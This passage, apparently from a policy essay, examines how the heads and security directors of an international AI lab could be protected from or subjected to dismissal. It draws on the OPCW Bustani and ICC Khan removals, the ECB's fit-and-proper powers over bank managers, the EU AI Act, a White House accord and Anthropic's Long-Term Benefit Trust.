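In the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, such protection would have to cover the Director of Security, whom the Executive Director can dismiss. The Director of Security enforces the lab's safety and security framework together with the Scaling and Deployment Board, a board of independent experts.

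Suppose a model is unexpectedly good at synthetic biology. The framework requires stronger protection against theft for models above a certain level of capability, and the Director of Security thinks putting it in place will take six weeks. The Executive Director believes the existing protection is good enough and wants to start training a larger version on Monday.

The Executive Director can overrule the other directors, so the Director of Security's objection doesn't stop the run. The political board has to approve the run if it is a major scaling decision, but the lab's leadership has full autonomy over day-to-day business. The Executive Director has an obvious reason to call the run day-to-day business, and the blueprint doesn't specify who decides how to classify it.

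The Director of Security can take the dispute to the Scaling and Deployment Board. Its experts can audit whether the lab is following the framework and advise the political board to stop the run. But they have no stated power to stop it themselves, and the political board, made up of politicians from twenty countries, may not respond by Monday.

At this point the Executive Director can dismiss the Director of Security and appoint someone who accepts the existing protection. The leadership reports to the political board only once a quarter, so unless the experts alert the board, its members might not learn of the dismissal until after the run has finished.

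The Mission Alignment Board works more slowly, so it would help the next Director of Security more than the one who lost the job. It could investigate why the Director lost the job, since it audits strategic matters, and it can publish parts of its findings without interference from management. It could also propose protection for the post in the lab's Responsible Governance Plan, which it drafts.

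If the Executive Director needs the political board's consent for the dismissal, the Director of Security stays in office, with full access, while the board considers the request. Board members learn of the dispute before the dismissal, and the Executive Director has to explain to them why a Director of Security who wants a six-week delay should be dismissed. This might deter an Executive Director with a weak case from making the request.

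The number of votes needed for consent could decide the outcome. If thirteen of the twenty states support the run and each has one vote, the Executive Director gets consent to dismiss the Director of Security under a simple majority but not under a two-thirds rule, which requires fourteen. Under the two-thirds rule, the seven objecting states could keep the Director of Security in office even though they couldn't dismiss the Executive Director. If the board doesn't reply, the answer should count as no. Otherwise the Executive Director could get consent by making the request just before a holiday, when the board may not respond in time.

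Requiring consent to the dismissal would not be enough by itself, because the Executive Director could leave the Director of Security in place, overrule the objection and start the run on Monday anyway. The lab also needs a rule that an objection under the framework stands until the political board decides otherwise, perhaps on the advice of the Scaling and Deployment Board. It would still need the consent rule, because otherwise the Executive Director could replace the objector with someone who withdraws the objection.

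With this protection, a Director of Security who is bad at the job, or who objects to everything, could stay for months because seven governments find the delays convenient. The lab must also be able to act at once if the Director of Security is suspected of leaking model weights. In that case the Executive Director could suspend their access for a few days, while a stand-in approved by the Scaling and Deployment Board takes over their powers, including the power to object.

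### Does a veto change who gets the job?

The main objection to protected posts is that they change who gets picked. An Executive Director who can dismiss a troublesome security chief can risk appointing a strong-minded expert. If the security chief can block a run and nobody can easily remove them, the Executive Director will prefer someone who rarely objects.

Suppose ten runs during one term are dangerous. An independent-minded security chief would object to eight of them, and a compliant one would object to two. If no veto protects the chief, the Executive Director appoints the independent candidate but circumvents half of the objections, so four dangerous runs are stopped. If a veto protects the chief, the Executive Director appoints the compliant candidate, whose two objections both succeed, so only two are stopped. On these numbers, the veto makes the lab less safe, and it would help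 only if the compliant candidate objected to more than four of the runs.

The objection is strongest when the Executive Director has a free choice of candidate. If the political board must also approve the appointment, and rejects the compliant candidate, the independent one gets the job with full protection and stops all eight runs. The board would need to tell the two apart, and the vetting committee would be well suited to help with that. The Scaling and Deployment Board could also draw up a list of three qualified people and let the Executive Director choose among them. That would leave some room for personal trust, which the Executive Director and the appointee will need because they will argue about security every week.

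An Executive Director also probably would not appoint an independent candidate to a post without protection from dismissal. Dismissing a security chief is embarrassing and may frighten the staff, so picking a loyal one from the start is easier. Good candidates might not want a job they could lose for doing it properly. Protection could therefore attract better applicants, even as it makes the Executive Director choosier.

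OpenAI's committee offers a little evidence that a veto doesn't always lead to compliant appointments. Two years after it gained the power to delay launches, the Foundation added Christiano, who had no reputation for going easy on the industry. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he did not think AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he is one member of a committee, and he joined weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had good reason to show that it took oversight seriously. A lab under less public pressure might choose differently.

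## Grounds for removal, fair procedure and review

If a treaty protects the head or security director of a lab from dismissal, it also has to define the grounds for removing them. These definitions matter in court as well as in the council, because an official removed without a valid reason may be able to have a tribunal overturn the decision.

### At-will and for-cause removal

Under at-will removal, the council can dismiss an official for any reason, provided enough states vote for it. Under for-cause removal, it also needs one of the grounds listed in the treaty, such as serious misconduct or incapacity.

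An at-will rule lets the council remove a head for poor judgement. Suppose the head of the lab of twenty states sincerely believes the disputed training run is safe and has followed every procedure, but was wrong about two earlier models. That isn't misconduct, so under a for-cause rule even a unanimous council would have to wait for the term to end. An at-will rule also helps when misconduct is real but hard to prove, as is likely when the head controls the logs, the test results and the staff who could explain them.

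A for-cause rule protects the head from governments. Suppose the head tells the council that a large contributor has tried to copy the lab's model weights. If that contributor and its allies can dismiss the head without giving a reason, the next head will hesitate to make a similar report.

A treaty can narrow the gap by listing grounds for removal that address the dangers of AI. Starting a run without a required approval, hiding a failed safety test or ignoring an objection under the safety framework could each count as serious misconduct. These grounds would not cover a head who is honest but has poor judgement. The council could restrain such a head only by refusing runs or declining to renew the head's term.

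Some governments would like "loss of confidence" to count as a ground for removal, but it gives the head hardly more protection than at-will removal unless the council has to name the acts that destroyed its confidence. The states that want the dismissal can create the ground themselves by saying they no longer trust the head. The head can't disprove that with evidence, as they could disprove a charge of hiding a test by producing the test. Those governments argue that a head can't do the job without the member states' trust, because if the states stop sharing money, chips and intelligence with the lab, it suffers even if the head has done nothing wrong.

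The council could also be allowed to remove the head without alleging fault, provided that it had more votes than usual and paid the head's salary for the rest of the term. Third World Network describes a modest precedent for the payment. A tribunal found that WTO staff members, who had asked for three months' salary, were entitled to an indemnity because the organization had ended their employment for its own needs.

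### The elements of a fair procedure

Whatever the ground, someone has to establish the facts before the states vote. A fair procedure has six elements:

- The official gets written notice of the charge. A head can answer "you hid the test results of 3 March" but not "you have managed the lab badly".
- Someone who will not vote on the outcome investigates. Otherwise the seven states that oppose the run could collect the evidence against its main supporter.
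- The official gets a hearing, with access to the evidence and a chance to call witnesses.
- The council gives reasons for its decision, so that a court can check them and the next head knows what to avoid.
- The official can appeal to a body that the council does not control.
- That body can order a remedy, such as reinstatement or compensation.

The two best-known dismissals of international officials each lacked some of these elements, and the consequences were very different.

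### José Bustani and the chemical weapons organisation

José Bustani, a Brazilian, became Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in May 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term was due to end, the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, until 12 May 2005.

According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, the US representative told Bustani on 28 February 2002 of Washington's criticisms of his management and asked him to resign. On 21 March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council, a smaller organ that prepares decisions for the full membership. The motion fell well short of the required two-thirds of all members, with seventeen votes for, five against and eighteen abstentions.

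Bustani stayed, so the United States called a special session of the Conference, where every member state has a vote. It accused him of negligence, poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale, and he responded to the charges. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The yes votes were 87% of those cast for or against, but they came from less than half of the 98 states that took part. Under CERN's rule, which gives an abstention the same effect as a no, Bustani would have kept his job.

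Bustani, the head of the OPCW, challenged his dismissal before the ILO tribunal. The OPCW argued that he was not a staff member, since the staff worked under him, and that his dismissal was a political decision which no employment tribunal could review. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the head of the organisation is an international civil servant like the rest of the staff, and that ending an appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political. The staff rules also required complaints to go first to an internal appeals body, but the tribunal let Bustani skip this step. His own office had set up that body, and his successor would have made the final decision on its advice.

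On the merits, the tribunal found that the United States had convened the session correctly. But the decision to dismiss Bustani gave no basis except a "lack of confidence in the present Director-General", which the tribunal called extremely vague. It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that this protection would be worthless if the states could end the term at their "unfettered discretion". It said the states could dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after the head had been able to present a defence before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had been given no such opportunity.

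The tribunal set the decision aside. It awarded Bustani his salary for the remaining three years or so of his term, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and meant to give that money to the OPCW's programme of help for developing countries.

Bustani did not ask for his job back, and the tribunal did not reinstate him. It issued its judgment on 16 July 2003, 450 days after the vote, and by his own account the OPCW had found his successor within two months. The tribunal did not decide whether the American charges were true. Because Bustani had already won, it also did not examine his claim that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

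The OPCW had to pay the compensation, so all its member states bore the cost, including those that had voted to keep Bustani. A similar award would be trivial for an AI lab that costs tens of billions of euros. A government that badly wanted a different head would gladly have the lab pay three years' salary to get one. If the treaty is meant to deter such dismissals, it needs a remedy that takes effect before a successor has settled in.

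The ruling has its critics. *Casenote*, a commentary on the case, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. On that view, a court for staff disputes should not have overruled the member states on a political matter. But the tribunal left the states free to choose the head, let the term expire and dismiss the head for grave misconduct.

For a lab that accepts the ILO tribunal, this casts doubt on clauses that look like at-will removal. CERN's express power to dismiss its Director-General, for example, comes with no list of grounds. CERN's Council has the stronger legal position, because the chemical weapons treaty gave the Conference an express power to appoint its Director-General but none to dismiss one. Still, a dismissed CERN Director-General could cite the passage on unfettered discretion against the Council. An AI lab's treaty would be safer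 if it explicitly stated any power to remove without fault, and if the head's contract repeated that power from the first day.

### The Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires cause to remove its Prosecutor. Article 46 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets member states do so for serious misconduct or a serious breach of duty, by an absolute majority (63 of the current 125 members). They first used this power in July 2026, to remove Karim Khan.

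The case took two years. According to Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court who is highly critical of the process, the court's oversight office received allegations of sexual harassment against Khan in the summer of 2024. It closed the matter because the alleged victim had not made a formal complaint. Khan has denied all the allegations against him.

*ICC prosecutor suspended over sexual misconduct allegations* (Hernandez, 2026) reported that the president of the Assembly, in which the member states vote, commissioned an outside investigation in November 2024. United Nations investigators carried it out. Khan kept working until May 2025, when he went on leave after much criticism, and a second woman came forward that August. The investigators delivered their report in December, and a panel of three judges received it to advise whether the findings amounted to misconduct.

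Both documents are confidential, and the leaks conflict. According to media reports cited by the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA, 2026), the investigators concluded that Khan had engaged in non-consensual sexual contact. Khan says that none of the report's 137 findings describes inappropriate conduct. The judges reportedly concluded unanimously that the findings did not establish misconduct.

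Part of the conflict may come from the standard of proof. Laucci explains that UN investigators look for reasonable grounds to believe that misconduct occurred, while UN tribunals require clear and convincing evidence, meaning that misconduct is highly probable. The ILO tribunal, which hears staff cases from the ICC, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the same evidence can meet one standard and fail another. JusticeInfo's *ICC* reports that Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, blames the investigation, which he says protected senior officials by making no clear findings of fact. An AI lab should choose its standard before evidence collection starts and tell the investigators what it is.

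The judges' opinion was only advisory, and on 1 April 2026 the Assembly's Bureau, a committee of 21 states, reportedly voted 15 to 4, with two abstentions, to go ahead anyway. It suspended Khan on 8 June, and on 24 July the full membership removed him by 82 votes to 13, with 15 abstentions, as Just Security's *The Court That Removed Its Own Prosecutor* reported. That was nineteen more votes than Article 46 required, but two fewer than CERN's threshold of two-thirds of all members would have required.

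Laucci thinks the Bureau exceeded its powers. He reads the rules as letting it disagree with the judges about how serious the misconduct they found was, but not find misconduct where they had found none. He concedes that two of the provisions don't fit together well. Opinio Juris' *Removing the ICC Prosecutor* (2026) argued before the vote that the states were entitled to know why the Bureau had set aside the judges' advice, and that its reasons should be able to withstand a tribunal's review.

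The states had also rewritten the disciplinary rules in December 2025, while the case was under way. Jimenez Martinez (2026), in *Strengthening Internal Accountability at the International Criminal Court*, considers the new rules much better. They give the accused an explicit right to nominate witnesses and to see the investigators' report, the evidence behind it and the panel's opinion. But he finds it unclear whether the old or the new rules applied to Khan. He would have preferred the states to finish the case first and learn from it.

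Eleven states had lost their right to vote because they owed the court money, but at the session the Assembly restored it to every state that asked, according to the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official*. This didn't change the result, because the margin was nineteen votes. In a council of twenty, restoring two votes could decide who runs the lab, so the treaty should fix the list of voters before a case begins.

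Others besides Khan's side have made this criticism. *Before the Assembly* says he should not return to his duties, but it also says that improvised procedures harmed the complainant, Khan and the court.

Opinio Juris' *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform* (2026) proposes that the states should vote on removal only after a judicial body has found a disciplinary offence. Laucci proposes the same and would also require the states to accept an acquittal. This would stop governments from deciding by vote that misconduct occurred, but it would also let three judges keep an official in office against the wishes of 82 states. For an AI lab, this division between judges and states makes sense where the charge concerns a past act, such as hiding a test, but a court cannot settle whether the head's judgement is too poor for the next training run.

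Khan's lawyers still talk of a legal challenge, which Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* considers unlikely to succeed. Abdul Koroma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, had told the member states that Khan would have considerable prospects on appeal, according to a report republished by the Lemkin Institute. It isn't settled which court could hear him. Karnavas, in *THE ICC AT AN INFLECTION POINT*, argues that the Prosecutor is an elected official rather than a staff member, and that the court's own review placed removals outside the ILO tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected a similar argument from the OPCW in 2003, but in that case it found that the OPCW's staff rules covered the organisation's head. UNESCO avoided the problem in 1999 by naming the tribunal in its Director-General's contract, and an AI lab could do the same by adding one sentence to its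 senior officials' contracts.

The member states plan to elect a successor in December 2027, according to the Turkish news report *UCM Taraf Devletler Meclisi, yeni başsavcı seçimini Aralık 2027'de yapacak*. Until then, Khan's two deputies take turns running the office for six months at a time. Between the start of Khan's leave and the election, the court will have gone two and a half years without an elected Prosecutor at work.

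### Removal by a single official

Bustani and Khan faced a vote, but the High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the international official who oversees the civilian side of the 1995 peace agreement, has removed elected officials without a vote and with little review.

A treaty could give an AI lab a similar overseer, who could dismiss its head overnight, without notice or the agreement of member governments. When a dismissal requires a vote, the state proposing it has to persuade other states, some of which will ask for evidence. If the overseer can act alone, court review is the only check. This power would be much easier to defend if it allowed only a suspension of a few days, after which the council had to decide on the dismissal.

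### Transfers that serve as punishment

An official who is moved to a new post at the same salary can also go to a tribunal. Suppose the safety director who became "senior adviser on long-term strategy" had just argued with the head about a failed test. The director could try to show that the move was a punishment, and so a disciplinary measure imposed without the required notice and hearing. But motives are hard to prove, and the head will probably have a memo justifying the move by the need for better long-term strategy.

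A director who challenges a transfer may do better to compare the duties of the old and new posts, because a tribunal can make this comparison without deciding what the manager was thinking. In Judgment 4488, the ILO tribunal set aside the transfer of a European Patent Office staff member to a post whose duties were not at the same level. It held that the transfer did not respect the person's dignity and awarded €35,000 in moral damages, according to Techrights (2022).

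The tribunal also gave weight to the report of an internal appeals body that had examined the transfer. According to a summary by SUEPO, the patent office's staff union, such a report deserves considerable deference if its analysis is balanced and its conclusions are rational. A lab with a competent internal panel could therefore get a credible finding within weeks, and a head who ignored it would be in a weak position if the dispute later went to a tribunal.

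Comparing duties does not identify every punishment. If the head makes a safety director who has raised objections the director of finance, the level is the same, but the lab loses that person's scrutiny of safety. Motive therefore matters again in such cases. The treaty could presume that any transfer within six months of a safety objection is a punishment unless the head shows otherwise.

Tribunals can put people back in their jobs. The Kluwer Patent Blog reported that the ILO tribunal ordered the European Patent Office to reinstate Ion Brumme, a union leader, in the position he held immediately before his dismissal. Reinstatement is a better remedy than money for a safety director, unless the disputed model has finished training in the meantime. The lab could postpone a contested transfer until its internal panel has ruled.

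### When a state shuts an official out

Governments can sideline an official without going through the organisation. When Latvia suspended its central bank governor, Rimšēvičs, in 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) also lost a policymaker, because he sat on its Governing Council.

Both Rimšēvičs and the ECB sued, and the EU Court of Justice struck down the national decision. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice annuls the suspension of a central bank governor* explains that the ECB's statute gives the Court jurisdiction over decisions to relieve a governor from office. This is unusual. According to Smits's *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, someone who thinks a national measure breaks EU law normally has to go to a national court, which can ask the EU court how to interpret the law.

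According to Trend, which relayed a Reuters report, the court accepted that a state may need to suspend a governor during an investigation, but only if there are sufficient indications of serious misconduct. Latvia had produced no evidence of the bribery it alleged. The ruling took a year and concerned only the suspension, so it was not an acquittal.

The country that hosts an AI lab would have even simpler methods. If the head is a foreigner, it could refuse to renew the visa. If the work requires a national security clearance, it could withdraw that, and the head could no longer enter the data centre or read the test results. The head would keep the title and salary, and the council would not have voted. Such a measure is a suspension if judged by its effect, as the EU court judged Latvia's measure, and it amounts to removal if it has no end date.

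The ICC has faced a similar problem. Its member states held the session on Khan in New York, and Laucci writes that American sanctions prevented Khan from attending to plead his case. By late 2026 the United States had barred 13 current and former court staff from the country, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. It had also sanctioned the court as an institution, giving American companies 180 days to wind down their dealings with it. The court has already replaced its Microsoft software, but an AI lab could not replace rented American computing power as easily, wherever its head lived.

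The host agreement should therefore oblige the host state to admit the head for the whole term. If the host suspects espionage, it could exclude the head for a week while security-cleared judges from several member states examine its evidence. If the host showed them no evidence, the exclusion would lapse. Another safeguard, based on the ECB's lawsuit, would be to let the lab itself bring the case, because an excluded head may lack the money or courage to sue a powerful government.

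These safeguards fail if the host country ignores the ruling. Latvia belonged to a legal system whose court could annul its decision, but a superpower that hosts the data centre may not accept any such court. A second site in another country would probably protect the post better than any legal clause, if the head could run the lab and block a training run from there.

### A timetable for an AI lab

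Suppose an engineer reports that the head of the lab has hidden a failed safety test and plans to start a large training run on Friday. The timetable below is meant to stop the run at once while still treating the head fairly. Dismissal again requires fourteen of twenty votes.

| Day | Step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The council's president and the chair of the safety committee suspend the head, freeze the run and give the head written notice of the charge | Both must sign, and there must be some evidence of serious misconduct |
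| 3 | The head answers before three independent judges | The judges end the suspension if the evidence is too thin |
| 7 | The council votes on whether to continue the suspension | Eleven votes, or the head returns |
| 28 | An outside investigator gives a report to the judges and the head | The head also gets the evidence behind it |
| 38 | The judges hear the head and publish their findings to the council | They give reasons |
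| 45 | The council votes on dismissal | Fourteen votes, on a charge the judges found proved, or the head returns |
| 75 | Last day to appeal | |
| 135 | The tribunal decides | It can reinstate the head |

Acting quickly conflicts with treating the head fairly, because a week's notice of the suspension would give the head time to prepare a defence, but also to delete the logs or start the run early. The lab therefore has to cut off the head's access on day 0, before hearing the head's side. That is unfair for three days, but the judges can quickly restore access, whereas nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.

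Four weeks is also short for an investigation, which could take longer if the investigator has to repeat the failed test on a large model. The judges could allow a single extension of three weeks. The head can't check the test results without access to the lab's computers, and should at least get an independent expert who has that access.

How sure the lab should be of a head's guilt before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose leaving a guilty head in charge does nine times as much harm as suspending an innocent one for six weeks. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of guilt is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If dismissing an innocent head does four times as much harm as that suspension, and reinstating a guilty one does nine times as much, the threshold for dismissal is 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%.

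A 31% threshold is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means 95% certainty, requiring it makes sense only if wrongly dismissing a head of the lab is nineteen times as bad as reinstating a guilty one. Few people would accept that ratio for someone who can start dangerous training runs. But the 31% threshold accounts only for the harm in a single case. If governments could dismiss heads for misconduct on a 31% suspicion, they would find such suspicions whenever they wanted to remove someone, and later heads would know they could be dismissed this way.

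If the judges on day 45 think the head probably hid the test but can't be certain, the council couldn't dismiss the head for misconduct. Sixteen of the twenty states could still use removal without fault, which ends the head's term with full pay and no finding of guilt. They would have to give reasons and hear the head first. That might satisfy a tribunal that follows the Bustani ruling, though no tribunal appears to have considered such a clause.

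The hardest choice is whether an appeal should suspend a dismissal. In 2024 the ICC suspended an elected official's reprimand and fine of three months' salary until any appeal had concluded (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2024). A lab can wait for a fine, but if an appeal also suspended dismissals, a head who had hidden a failed test would be back in charge for three months. The dismissal should therefore take effect on day 45. To keep reinstatement possible, the council would appoint only an acting head until day 135, even if this risked losing an excellent permanent candidate to another job.

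When a suspended head returns after 45 days, the frozen run may have lost its slot on the computers and the best engineers may have left. A false charge would then have given states that opposed the run much of what they wanted. The treaty could forbid a second suspension on the same facts and give the returning head's project the next free slot, but the project would still have lost six weeks.

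## Whether the power could reach the managers of a private company

If the disputed training run belongs to a private company, the council normally cannot dismiss the company's managers, because the law of the place where the company is incorporated leaves the choice of managers to its shareholders and directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so a resolution by twenty governments dismissing either company's chief executive would not by itself remove that person from office, even if it were unanimous.

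An international body could gain power over a private company's managers through a national statute, a contract with the company, a share in it or a seat on its board. Each needs the consent of someone who may not want to give it.

### Statute, contract, share or seat

The host state could grant this power by statute without the owners' consent. The statute could let the body dismiss managers directly, or it could have a national regulator do so at the body's request. American banking regulators can already remove a bank's officers and directors, so Congress would be familiar with the idea, though not with giving foreign governments a say. Using a national regulator would be easier to defend, because an American agency would issue the order and an American court could review it. But if the agency could refuse, the seven states that object to the run would have to persuade the council and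 then the agency.

A statute in only one country might also drive companies abroad, so the participating states would need matching laws. These should probably cover any company that trains large models on their territory, wherever it is incorporated.

Under a contract, the company would promise to replace a manager at the body's request, in return for money, chips or access to data. The host state would only have to allow the contract, but the company's board would have to agree to it, and company law limits how far directors can give up their judgement about who should run the business. If the company broke its promise, a court would be more likely to award damages than to order the dismissal of a chief executive. The body's leverage would therefore come mainly from what it could stop supplying. An international project that pays for most of a contractor's work would have far more leverage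 than a body that provides a tenth of the company's chips.

A public authority has already used an agreement to influence a board appointment at OpenAI. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, OpenAI set out its new structure in a memorandum with California's attorney general, which Delaware's attorney general endorsed. The memorandum required the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation to add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) notes that Paul Christiano's appointment met this condition about six weeks before the deadline.

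The attorney general influenced what kind of director the Foundation added, but did not choose the person. That influence came from OpenAI's need to restructure without a legal fight. To have similar influence, an international body would need to control some other approval that a company badly wanted.

Buying shares would let the body vote for directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. But the owners would have to be willing to sell, and the host state would have to let foreign governments buy into a company it may regard as a military asset. Even then, ordinary shares may give very little control. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the public offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Buying all of them would have cost about $93.5 billion and still left the body outvoted on general matters, because Anthropic's seven co-founders control a single share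 that carries 50.1% of those votes (*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, The Straits Times).

A special share with its own right to appoint directors would be far cheaper, but the existing owners would have to change the company's charter to create it, and they would want a good reason.

Finally, the owners could give the body one or more seats on the board. One director on a board of seven can see the board's papers and ask awkward questions, but can't dismiss anyone alone. Four seats would give the body a majority, and the owners would lose control of the company. Directors owe their duties to the company, whoever nominated them. A director who passed confidential papers to twenty governments, or followed their instructions in voting to dismiss the chief executive, could breach those duties.

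### How the European Central Bank removes bank managers

The European Central Bank (ECB) can already remove the managers of private banks. Article 16(2)(m) of Council Regulation 1024/2013, reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* (2021), allows it to remove members of a bank's management body at any time if they do not meet the legal requirements for their posts.

According to EUDAIMONIA (2024), a comparative table of the legal rules on how EU bodies are set up, the ECB alone is responsible for the significant banks in the system, while national authorities supervise the smaller ones. The banks pay for supervision through charges, which helps keep the supervisor independent because no government can threaten to cut its budget over an unwelcome decision about a manager.

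Supervisors call the test "fit and proper". It has five criteria:

- The manager has enough knowledge, skill and experience for the post.
- The manager has a good reputation, which a criminal case or a serious breach of financial rules could damage.
- The manager can think independently and has no conflict of interest too serious to manage.
- The manager has enough time for the job.
- The members of the management body have the right range of knowledge between them.

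The detailed rules come from an EU directive that each country has written into its own law, so the ECB often applies national law when it judges a manager.

None of the five criteria directly tests whether a manager's decisions are wise. A banker can meet them all and still make large, lawful loans that turn out badly. An AI company's chief executive who sincerely believed a dangerous run was safe could meet similar criteria, just as the honest head of a treaty lab could keep the post under a for-cause rule. A chief executive who hid a failed safety test would probably fail the one on reputation.

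The bank usually starts the process by choosing a manager and notifying the national supervisor. Staff at the supervisor and the ECB examine the file and may interview the candidate. The ECB can then approve the candidate, refuse, or approve with conditions, such as giving up another job or taking a course in risk management. It can also reassess a manager already in office if new facts emerge. Before it decides against anyone, it must give those affected a chance to respond.

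The bank normally chooses the replacement too, so in these cases the ECB has something like a confirmation veto and a power to remove managers for cause, but it cannot appoint them. Separate rules let it install temporary administrators at a bank in serious trouble, as it did at Italy's Banca Carige in 2019. An AI supervisor would need a similar power if the deputies who took over from a dismissed chief executive were just as keen to go ahead with the dangerous training run.

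A manager or bank that disagrees with a decision can ask for an internal review by the Administrative Board of Review. Under the text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 24 Administrative Board of Review* (2013), the board consists of five people of high repute from the member states and checks both the procedure and the substance of the decision. The request must arrive within a month, and the board has up to two months to give its opinion, which does not bind the ECB. The decision normally stays in force during the review, though the ECB's Governing Council can suspend it. The EU courts can also annul the decision.

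In 2024, the ECB received notice of 1,557 fit and proper assessments, about six every working day, according to PwC Legal. PwC Legal also describes increased use of extra provisions attached to decisions to address concerns. The total shows that the ECB uses its power over managers mostly for routine checks and only rarely for dismissals. It does not show how many managers failed, and a count of formal refusals would miss the candidates whom banks withdrew because they expected a refusal.

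That routine would be hard to reproduce in AI. If six companies had ten directors each, a supervisor would have sixty people to assess, about as many as the ECB handles in a fortnight. The workload would be small, but the supervisor would have few ordinary cases from which to develop consistent standards, and each refusal could become a dispute between governments.

### Why this works for banks

The ECB's power depends above all on binding supranational law and on the bank's licence. An EU regulation binds banks directly, so a government can't simply ignore a decision to remove a banker it likes. The ECB can also withdraw a bank's licence, so a bank that kept a removed manager in charge would risk losing its right to take deposits, and with it most of its business.

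Euro-area governments had strong reasons to accept this, because they share a currency and the failure of a large bank in one country can be expensive for the others. They also did not need to amend the EU treaties, which already allowed them to give the ECB supervisory tasks by a unanimous vote. They could not use the same arrangement for AI companies, because the regulation limits the ECB's supervisory tasks to banks, as the extract published by EU Monitor shows.

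No supranational body currently has authority over American AI companies comparable to the ECB's authority over banks in the euro area, and neither the United States nor the EU requires a general licence to train a frontier model. Countries could create such a licence, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, and add a condition about the company's managers. But a company could keep training models without the licence unless the country where it trains them took part.

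The EU might try to use access to its market as a substitute, by allowing a company to sell AI models there only if its managers passed a fitness test. If the chief executive of an American company that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe failed the test, the company could dismiss the chief executive or lose that revenue. It might well choose to lose the revenue, particularly if the chief executive was also a founder with great influence over the board. Unlike a bank without a licence, the company could still operate, and could start the disputed run in Texas with revenue from customers elsewhere.

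Control over market access would still give some leverage over a company that depends heavily on European customers, or one whose directors already doubted the chief executive and wanted a reason to act.

### What the EU AI Act and the White House Accord allow

The EU AI Act does not give the European Commission the power to remove a company's managers. The Commission can request information from the developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

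For a company with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.8 billion. Shareholders might demand a new chief executive after a fine of that size, but they and the board would decide whether to make the change. The company could also pay the fine and keep the manager whose decision had caused it.

The Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models deals a little more directly with managers. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to defining who in the organisation is responsible for managing systemic risks. This makes it easier to identify whom to blame, but gives the Commission no say in whether that person keeps the job.

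The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, creates no power of removal either, judging by the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for overseeing all this. The committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The quoted text includes no fitness test for managers and doesn't let the auditor or the government dismiss anyone.

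Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor appointed by government, so the companies choose their own. An auditor who concluded that the chief executive was the main danger could report this to the committee, but its members might owe their board seats to the chief executive's allies.

Anthropic has a board committee for safety and risk. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An international body would need a seat on the board before it could join a committee like this.

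The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops. If Congress did so, it could add a fitness test for the managers responsible for safety. An American regulator would presumably apply the test, but the law could require it to consider evidence from an international body.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The most direct forms of outside control over AI companies' boards are private arrangements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to protect its mission of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic created a class of stock that lets the Trust elect and remove some of the company's directors, and arranged for this power to grow in stages.

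The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can only change the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Published accounts differ on how much of the board they can change. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) says the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, which would be a majority. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which describes Anthropic's stock market filing, says the Trust elects only three directors on its own. The other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority of the votes, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

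Suppose the Trust wants to dismiss the chief executive over a dangerous training run, and the three directors elected by the shareholders oppose the dismissal. The Trust can replace its own three directors until it has three reliable votes, but it needs four. If the seventh director also opposes the dismissal, the Trust can't replace that director without the committee's consent. If the seventh seat is empty because the Trust and the committee can't agree on a candidate, the vote is three to three and the chief executive stays.

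A tied board might also be unable to stop the run. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, had not seen anything in the filing that explicitly required the board to decide questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. If such decisions belong to management, three directors who oppose the run need a fourth vote to intervene.

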